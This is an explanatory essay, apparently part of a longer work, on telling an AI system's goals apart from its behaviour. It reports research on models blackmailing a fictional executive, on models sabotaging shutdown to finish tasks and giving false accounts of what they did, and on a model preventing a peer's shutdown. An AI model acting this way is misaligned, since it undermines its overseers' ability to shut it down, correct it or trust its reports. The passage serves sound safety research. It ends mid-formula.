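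They used four models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron version of Llama, and DeepSeek R1. For each model they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. For every sentence in the reasoning, they had the model write 100 new continuations of the text before it, at temperature 0.7. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function, such as self-preservation or making a plan.

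The basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the responses with and without it:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence at position *i*, Tᵢ is the new sentence in its place, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A and A′ are the responses with the original sentence and after resampling. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

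D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln[ P(a) / Q(a) ]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q match. With natural logarithms, it is the average evidence per run, in nats, for P over Q when P is the true distribution.

This measure has a weakness, because deleted content often comes back. The prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to the sentence are still there, so the model may write much the same thing a few lines later. On the basic measure, all the kinds of sentence looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues therefore measured a sentence's *resilience*. They resample from the sentence, look through the new text for the closest match to the original, and, if the match is close enough, resample again from there. The score is the number of rounds the content survives. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears at that point or later:

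importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If two responses were equally likely, raising the probability of one from 50% to 54% would give about 0.003 nats. At that rate, it would take about 26,000 runs to gather as much evidence as the invented courier example gave in 100. Sentences that formed a plan, such as deciding to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations and have little influence on the decision.

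They also inserted sentences into the reasoning. Handwritten doubts or ethical worries barely changed how often the models blackmailed Kyle, but similar sentences that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. This fits the rule about changing nothing else, since a sentence the model would never have written is odd in addition to having new content. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. On mathematics problems the order reversed, with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for the model's own. Inserted statements about survival had almost no effect on blackmail, whether they were handwritten or produced by the model.

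All of this depends on deciding when two sentences have the same content. Macar and colleagues convert each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is high when they point in similar directions. They set the cut-off at the median similarity, which is convenient but doesn't mark where meaning changes. The method might therefore count "I must survive" and "I can't finish my work if they wipe me" as different. If it misses paraphrases like this, it records an idea as gone while the idea still has an effect, and so underestimates both the idea's resilience and its effect. A looser standard for a match would catch more paraphrases, but it would leave fewer continuations to study, and those would be more unusual.

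The second formula also selects continuations by what happens later in them. A model that never mentions survival again may already have accepted the wipe for some other reason. This selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of removing the sentence, so it doesn't easily explain an effect near zero. Mistakes by the model that judges the responses are a bigger concern here, because random errors would make the two distributions look more alike. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1-mini was told to prioritize the self-preservation label even for a plan that emphasized survival, so the category may include some sentences that do more than declare a motive.

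Even a perfect filter would remove only part of the influence, because it acts from the deleted sentence onwards and leaves earlier remarks about survival in place. Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows why those remarks could matter. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured one wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved growing portions of the reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A concern for survival could be spread through the reasoning in the same way.

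Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding and don't treat it as proof that the models have no survival goal. That caution seems right, because the planned wipe is still in the emails after every deletion, so a model trying to avoid it wouldn't need to write that aim down again. Similarly, Romeo would still climb the wall if someone stopped him from saying that he loved Juliet. To test for the goal more directly, an experimenter could remove the wipe from the emails, leave the affair in, and count how often the models still threaten Kyle.

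## Telling apart goals that produce the same behaviour

Blocking routes can't show whether the courier is after the parcel or the lamp, because both are at the depot. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a similar problem for Braithwaite's account of goals in 1963. He called it the "difficulty of multiple goals". His example, which Tugby discusses, was a cat crouching at a mousehole. Its crouching is consistent with waiting for a bird, though we assume it is waiting for a mouse.

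Scheffler was writing about behaviour that never reaches its goal. If the cat eventually catches a mouse, it is less likely to have been after a bird. But the courier reaches the depot almost every time, and it is still hard to tell which goal it has.

One could ask what the cat would do in other situations. Scheffler pointed out that it would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, yet nobody thinks it was crouching there for cream. An experimenter who puts out cream to find out whether the cat wants it may therefore create the goal they detect. Tugby also describes the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses slightly and wounds its prey without killing it. However often we test this bird, it will behave as if it were trying to wound.

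Both examples are a problem for anyone who wants to define a goal by what a system would do, but less of a problem for someone who only wants evidence about which goal a system has. Four kinds of experiment can provide such evidence, though all can mislead.

### Separating the outcomes

The most direct experiment puts the parcel and the lamp in different places. If the courier wants the parcel, it should go wherever the parcel is. The invented fork separated them this way, but a preference for one arm could explain the result, so the experimenter should swap the objects in half the runs. The objects also need to be equally easy to find. If the courier can see the lamp from the junction but the parcel is round a bend, it may go to the lamp because it doesn't know where the parcel is.

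In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright used a similar experiment to separate what an organism pursues from what it gains. Certain freshwater plankton change their depth over a day, which Wright said keeps their oxygen supply constant. Oxygen normally varies with sunlight, but experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are tracking the light rather than the oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that the benefit can differ from the goal.

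The best-known AI case with this structure comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

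Di Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end without the coin. This distinction helps with cases like Ehring's bird. If an agent gets past every obstacle in the level but leaves the coin behind, a lack of skill at collecting coins probably isn't the only reason.

Counting coins alone could have given the wrong impression, since an agent can pick up a coin that happens to be on its way. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level collected it in 59.13% of levels when its position was random, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it sought the coin out.

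Moving the coin still leaves several possible goals. The agent might have been trying to reach the end of the level, reach a wall, or keep moving right. A wall in the middle of the level would help distinguish these, but someone first has to think of reaching a wall as a possible goal, because experiments of this kind can't rule out goals that nobody has considered.

Researchers can also separate the outcomes during training, which changes what the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coins over the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent pursued coins anywhere in a level.

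### Supplying the outcome in advance

Another experiment is to give the courier a parcel before it sets out. If it wants only a parcel, it should stay where it is, but if it wants the lamp, it should still go to the depot.

If the courier goes anyway, it may want a second parcel. If it stays, the parcel may be too heavy to carry far. The experimenter can check whether weight is the reason by giving the courier an equally heavy box of stones on other runs. If it stays home with the stones too, the parcel probably hadn't satisfied it.

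An experimenter can supply an outcome to a language model by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that it will happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

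In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints when the user said the word but continued when the user said "apple".

Adding a sentence that tells a model an outcome has already been achieved may also affect its behaviour in other ways. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. If any change in behaviour counts as evidence of intention, the refusal is evidence that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. If it did know all along, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm, and they allow that teaching the user might then have been intentional. An experimenter could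 compare the refusal with GPT-4's response to a sentence that names the explosive but doesn't claim that the user already knows how to make it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Experimenters can also leave the outcome where it is and remove its value, a procedure psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. Then, with no lever available, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. When the lever returned, rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed it less than rats averse to the free food.

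The lever delivered no food during the final test, because the rats could otherwise have learned from each unpleasant pellet to stop pressing. Without pellets, they had to combine what they remembered about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Illness might also have made the rats less active in general, so a comparison group was made ill after eating the free food instead, which gave them no reason to stop pressing.

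If an action depends on the value of its outcome, it should become less frequent as soon as the outcome loses its value. An action that continues is harder to interpret. In 1982, Adams reported that rats given much more training kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever alone. Someone who didn't know about the long training might instead have concluded that the rats wanted something other than the food.

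In a similar test for the courier, the experimenter would teach it, away from the depot, that parcels are worthless, then check whether it still sets out when both objects are at the depot. A courier that wants the lamp should still go. But if the experimenter teaches it by retraining the network, the courier may learn to make fewer trips of any kind. As with the rats, a comparison group can help. The experimenter would retrain a second courier in the same way to treat lamps as worthless and check whether it also makes fewer trips.

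### Cutting the link between means and end

Suppose the depot is dark, and the invented courier always picks up the lamp before looking for the parcel. It may want the lamp only for its light. The experimenter can test this by installing ceiling lights. If the courier then leaves the lamp alone, the lamp was probably a means to finding the parcel. Handing out cheese at random was the same kind of test for the mouse on the ice.

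A courier that keeps picking up the lamp may value the lamp for its own sake, but it may also be acting out of habit or not yet have learned that it can rely on the ceiling lights. Likewise, Arghal and colleagues' model, which collected a useless key, may not have learned that the key was useless. The experimenter should therefore give the system time to learn about the change and check that it has.

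Supplying the lamp in advance wouldn't have answered this question, because a courier that already has a lamp doesn't need to pick one up, whether it wants the lamp for its own sake or for its light.

### Ends, means and side effects

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman used two imaginary bomber pilots to distinguish means from side effects. Both want to win a war, and both know that their bombs will kill children in a school. Terror Bomber attacks the school because he expects the deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory next door. The deaths are a means to victory for Terror Bomber but a side effect for Strategic Bomber, who foresees and causes them without aiming at them.

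Bratman distinguished the two pilots by how they plan. Terror Bomber has to work out how to make sure the children die. He would reject a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, because it would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber has no such reason to object, since his plan would still work if the school were empty. This criterion is functional because it depends on the role the deaths play in each pilot's reasoning. How the pilots respond to an evacuation is evidence about that role.

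Ward and colleagues make a related idea precise enough to calculate with. Suppose an agent chooses action *a* when it could have chosen *a′*. To test whether it intended some outcome Y, imagine that *a′* was guaranteed to bring about Y too. If *a′* would then have been at least as good for the agent, the agent chose *a* in order to cause Y:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; Y fixed as it would be under a)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent. Y can include several outcomes, but it must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it satisfies the condition.

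In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −2, and destroying Alice's car is worth −1 because he feels slightly bad about it. The fire is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Guaranteed even if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of the fire | Does Bob intend it? |
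|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance payout | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Garage burns down, with the usual consequences | 7 | 7 | Yes, as a means |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −1 | 7 | No |
| Payout and destruction of the car | 9 | 7 | Only the payout |

Bob wouldn't need to start the fire if he was going to get the payout anyway, or if lightning was going to burn the garage down and the insurer would pay for that. But the certain destruction of Alice's car would give him no reason not to start it. The last row shows why Y must be minimal. Guaranteeing both the payout and the car's destruction would make doing nothing better than starting the fire, but guaranteeing the payout alone already does that. Without the minimality requirement, any side effect could count as intended if it was combined with something Bob wanted.

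An agent may also act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs her 7, so giving is worth 18 − 7 = 11. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. If she could get one benefit without donating, she would still prefer to give, because 6 is less than 11. She would keep her money if she could get any two, worth 12, so each pair is a minimal set of benefits that would stop her giving if she could have them anyway. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because it isn't part of any minimal set.

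Because chance affects what happens, Ward and colleagues assess intention separately for each set of circumstances. They describe an app that picks videos to keep people watching. When a user falls asleep with the app running, the app still gets credit for the viewing time, but it doesn't intend that viewing because its choice of video made no difference.

They also base the calculation on the agent's own picture of the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

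An observer rarely knows what an agent believes or how much it values anything. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which requires only that the agent change its policy when someone fixes the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always chooses a best policy, whatever the experimenter changes, and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better. A habit-driven rat would not meet these conditions. The behavioural definition may also apply to any system that adapts its policy, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge is a very broad class.

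Testing for a change of policy takes many runs if the system is stochastic. Ward and colleagues treat any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy, but the GPT-4 demonstrations are individual exchanges, and GPT-4 might have given two different replies to the same prompt.

They also use the behavioural definition to reinterpret CoinRun. The agent that had trained with coins only at the end still ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it never intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end, so they conclude that it did.

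The second conclusion is less secure than it looks. Putting a coin in front of an agent doesn't quite guarantee the outcome, because the agent still has to take the coin. In the original training levels, reaching the coin also ended the episode. If the same rule applies during the test, an agent that touches the coin can't continue to the end of the level, whatever its goal. A cleaner test would credit the agent with the coin at the start and let the level continue.

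### Shutdown and the unfinished task

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system intends the means to its goals as well as the goals themselves, so it can intend to keep running without valuing its own survival. In one of their examples, a robot fetching coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends to do all three, though it may value only the coffee. A robot that valued its own survival might resist in the same way.

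This question became a practical dispute in July 2025, when Palisade Research published *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). In the experiment, language models were partway through a series of simple maths problems when a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Sabotage would have served either a goal of surviving or a goal of finishing the task, because a model that had shut down couldn't solve the remaining problems.

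The researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. Clearer instructions reduced the rates of resistance, but not to zero. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs even though the prompt told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished.

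Some results pointed towards self-preservation. When the prompt included a warning that the model was the only copy and would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models had probably recognised the unrealistic situation as fiction. When asked to explain themselves, the models often cited the need to finish the task, but some of their accounts of what they had done were false.

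Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind did a similar experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each of the following conditions 1,000 times.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| Same notice, after an earlier instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same instruction, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
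| Shutdown notice only after the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the three conditions where Gemini always complied, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

The condition that delayed the notice until after the task gives the clearest evidence about the goal. By then, a model that only wanted to finish the task had no reason to resist. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should still have resisted, but no model did. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so its true rate of non-compliance in that setting is probably below 0.3%.

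Giving shutdown priority is less conclusive. The instruction may have changed what the model was trying to do, just as naming the explosive may have changed GPT-4's priorities. The model could also have had a weak preference for survival all along, outweighed by its tendency to follow instructions. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may have had nothing to do with goals, because the new prompt also explained how to comply, and Gemini had sometimes failed only because it misunderstood this.

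The DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but mainly argues that this environment provides little evidence of one because so much depends on the wording. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well in the team's environment than the team's own prompts. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

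A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' report tried a prompt that described the task as earning points and awarded points for shutting down once the notice arrived. Three OpenAI models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort, avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs each. Adding a warning much like the one about never running again raised the highest rate only to 2 in 100. The commenter had adjusted the prompt using two of these models, so the rates are probably lower than they would be for a model not used in that process. Still, a strong desire to survive should have produced more resistance.

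These results favour task completion over self-preservation as the explanation for most of the resistance. Resistance increased after the warning about never running again, so self-preservation may have had some influence in Palisade's experiments, or the models may have been playing along with a dramatic story.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that the risk of models scheming or sabotaging to preserve themselves fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. But it also describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models even though the prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a peer with which it had a positive history in 99.7% of trials. Emphasis on a goal can't explain this result. The model may have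 wanted the peer to survive, or it may have been playing the loyal colleague that the story seemed to call for.

Even if the models in the 2025 experiments only wanted to finish their work, they still intended, under Ward and colleagues' definition, to stay running so that they could finish it. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Some argue that almost any unfinished task gives a model a new reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. Others worry less about a model that wants to stay running only as a means to finish a task, because an instruction that puts shutdown above the task should remove its reason to resist. That depends on the instruction working, and some of OpenAI's models still resisted when Schlatter and colleagues told them that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

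## Scoring how well a candidate goal explains behaviour

Separating the parcel from the lamp shows which one the courier goes to more often, but not how much of its behaviour that goal explains, or whether a description without goals would explain it just as well. Researchers have proposed several scores to measure this. The three below differ mainly in what they compare a goal with: a goal-free description, random choice, or the best the system could do with its abilities.

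### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can predict a system either from its mechanics or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the two into a calculation. We can describe a system as a *device* by specifying how it reacts to what is in front of it, or as an *agent* by specifying a goal and predicting moves that serve it.

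The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer starts with the layout, a record of the triangle's moves, and a set of possible descriptions of the triangle, some as a device and others as an agent. A device reacts only to the kind of cell ahead and the triangle's last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ different devices. Each device may also make random errors. Each agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε.

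The observer works out how probable the recorded moves are on average across the devices, and then across the agents. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, the result is:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)]

The averaging penalises each side for its flexibility. Suppose the triangle makes 25 moves, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. An observer who was certain from the start that the triangle wanted the red balloon and made no mistakes would give these moves a probability of 1. Averaging over every error rate reduces that to 1/26, and also averaging over four possible goals reduces it to about 1/104. If the triangle chose each move at random, the probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁵.

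The table shows how surprising five records were under each kind of description. Surprise is the negative logarithm of a record's probability under the description, in nats, so lower is better.

| Path | Surprise for devices | Surprise for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
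| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if the goal can change |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because a simple reaction rule would rarely have reached it.

For the fourth path, which description scores better depends on which agents the observer includes. The device description scores almost 28 nats better if the agent's goal is fixed, but the agent description scores 34 nats better if the agent can change its goal along the way.

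The formula has no option for "neither", which is a problem for the random path. It gives the device description a probability of 92%, but only because that description predicted the moves less badly than the agent description did. Both did worse than pure chance, which would have a surprise of 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 nats, lower than either figure in the table.

Being an agent in this sense doesn't require particular inner workings. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from the Go program AlphaGo that plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

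The observer's choice of devices matters too. If the observer allows every possible computer program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight, some of those programs are themselves planners with goals. A device can then imitate any agent, with a fixed penalty that depends on the length of the planner's program. Beyond that penalty, further behaviour adds no evidence for an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving slow programs less weight, and accept that the final probability depends on the observer.

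### Better than chance

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate it from the system's policy, a model of what each choice leads to, and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the goal. The calculation has three steps:

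1. For each average utility the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible.
2. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's choices, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

The first step allows for incompetence, since a system can pursue a goal without being good at it. For a single choice, the policies it produces have this form, where EU is the expected utility of an action:

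π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

This is the temperature formula for language models with β in place of 1/T. A large β means that utility has a strong influence on the choice, and β = 0 means it has none. For one choice among *n* actions, the score is:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] + ln n

If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up their contributions.

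At the invented courier's fork, give the parcel a utility of 1 and the lamp 0. The best-fitting β is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which makes the model choose the parcel 70% of the time, just as the courier does. The score is:

0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + ln 2 ≈ −0.61 + 0.69 = 0.08 nats

A courier that always chose the parcel would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for a two-way choice. Knowing that a courier has a 70% preference makes each choice only slightly easier to predict. The evidence that the preference exists can still be good. Over 100 runs the score adds up to about 8.2 nats, which means the results are about 3,700 times more likely under the fitted preference than under a fair coin.

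The lamp also scores 0.08, because a β of −0.85 makes the model avoid the lamp 70% of the time. A system's MEG score is as high for avoiding an outcome as for pursuing it, on the grounds that neither is likely to be an accident. To distinguish the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the system achieves less utility than random choice would. The parcel would then score 0.08 and the lamp −0.08.

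If the parcel was always on the left, "go left" scores 0.08, the same as "go to the parcel". If the experimenter swaps the objects in half the runs and the courier still goes to the parcel 70% of the time, whichever side it is on, "go to the parcel" still scores 0.08 but the score for "go left" drops to 0.

Even the corrected score is the same for the parcel goal and the lamp goal while both objects are at the depot. If we count route A, route B and stopping as three choices, the courier made them in 90, 6 and 4 runs. Both routes lead to both objects, so A and B have a utility of 1 and stopping has 0, whichever object the courier wants. The best-fitting policy for either goal takes each route 48% of the time and stops 4% of the time, so both goals score 0.27.

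"Taking route A" scores much higher, at 0.70, because neither object gives the courier a reason to prefer A to B. But that goal can't explain the courier's detours along B when A was closed. A utility function that assigns value to the parcel and subtracts a penalty for distance scores 0.71 with both routes open, and it also gives the courier a reason to take B when A is closed.

A high score only means that a goal predicts behaviour well in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. To avoid this, the observer has to define goals over something other than actions, such as where the system ends up. They add that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative, since that text is its action.

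The score can't separate ends from means either. If the courier's choices affect the parcel only through whether it reaches the depot, the best-scoring goal about the depot will score at least as high as the best-scoring goal about the parcel. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general.

They also tested MEG in a small grid with a cliff and wind. When they widened the target from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats, since a wider target is easier to reach by accident. They then used a neural network to find the goal that best explained the same behaviour, and that goal's score stayed between about 32 and 35 nats. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the goal used to calculate its policy. How finely a goal is described therefore affects both its score and how many goals are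 counted.

### When the system's choices make no difference

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this kind of score gives strange results when a system can't affect the outcome. They describe a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, a stone that craves cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. In all three cases, they say, the best possible behaviour is indistinguishable from random behaviour.

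MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal that its decisions can't affect. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to choose uniformly at random, so the goal predicts the system's decisions no better than random guessing does.

This answers the objection that MEG would count the mouse in the empty maze as goal-directed towards cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the mouse scores 0, but argue that, because 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only because none of them is goal-directed towards it at all by this measure.

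The example shows that a score of 0 is ambiguous. A mouse that searches the maze corner by corner scores the same as one that falls asleep, although the first probably wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a goal. Scoring the mouse against its beliefs about the maze might help, but the observer would first have to find out what they are.

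The stone's score depends on which options the observer assumes it has. If staying put is its only option, the score is ln 1 = 0. Now suppose the observer assumes it can stay, go left or go right, and the cheese is on the left. The stone always stays, so the best-fitting policy never goes left and chooses equally between the other two options. The score is then ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41, or −0.41 with the correction, as if the stone were avoiding the cheese. The model is wrong, because the stone could never have moved. An observer could more easily make the same mistake with a courier whose battery is flat.

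The mouse near the black hole also scores 0 if the observer records only whether it falls in. But if the observer records which side it falls in from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the answer depends on how you model the situation. This example is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because the observer can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether the side matters.

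### Comparing performance with ability

A system may score poorly on a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring the system's abilities first:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

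Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's measured abilities should allow 18 cm, and the model actually builds one of 17 cm. Then GD is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if a taller tower was possible. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated those abilities.

This could help explain the invented courier's 15 stalls when A was closed. Suppose a random mover would reach the depot in 25 of 100 runs. If the courier can follow B to the end in only 85 of 100 runs when someone leads it to the start, its 85 arrivals give a score of 1, and its limited ability to follow B could account for all 15 stalls. If it can do so in 97, the score is (85 − 25)/(97 − 25), or 0.83, and some of the stalls need another explanation.

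Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks with three to five blocks:

- In *information gathering*, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.
- In *cognitive effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible.
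- In *plan and execute*, it also has to build the towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in the reply.
- The *combined task* is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks itself.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested it separately on parts of the task, such as estimating the height of one block, listing possible arrangements, or building a specified arrangement. They then predicted how a model that fully used these abilities would perform by running 10,000 simulations for each task and setting, with errors drawn from the test results.

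They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their margins of error included a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

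Models that performed poorly didn't always score low. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did when tower-building was tested separately. The two GPT-4 models built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting difference between them.

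Longer conversations might have made the models worse at using their abilities. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they did the whole task without this guidance, so length wasn't the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, but not enough to close the gap.

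The method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless on the small tasks too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and score it too high. A model can also score low while strongly pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to be brief or to finish quickly, and measuring a block twenty times would conflict with both.

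Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could help with the stone and the black hole. But if nothing the system does affects the outcome, the best performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Different goals can produce identical choices, and any method that infers a goal from behaviour has to deal with this. Researchers who study this problem usually describe a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or step. The simplest example of the problem is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.

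Rescaling the utilities doesn't change choices either. A courier that values the parcel at 10 and the lamp at 5 makes the same choices as one that values them at 2 and 1, if both always pick the best option. MEG treats the two rewards as the same goal, because dividing the utilities by five and multiplying β by five gives the same policy. Behaviour can therefore show how much a system wants one thing relative to another, but not how intensely it wants either.

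A less obvious possibility is *reward shaping*. In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that one can add certain rewards along the way without changing which policies are best. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

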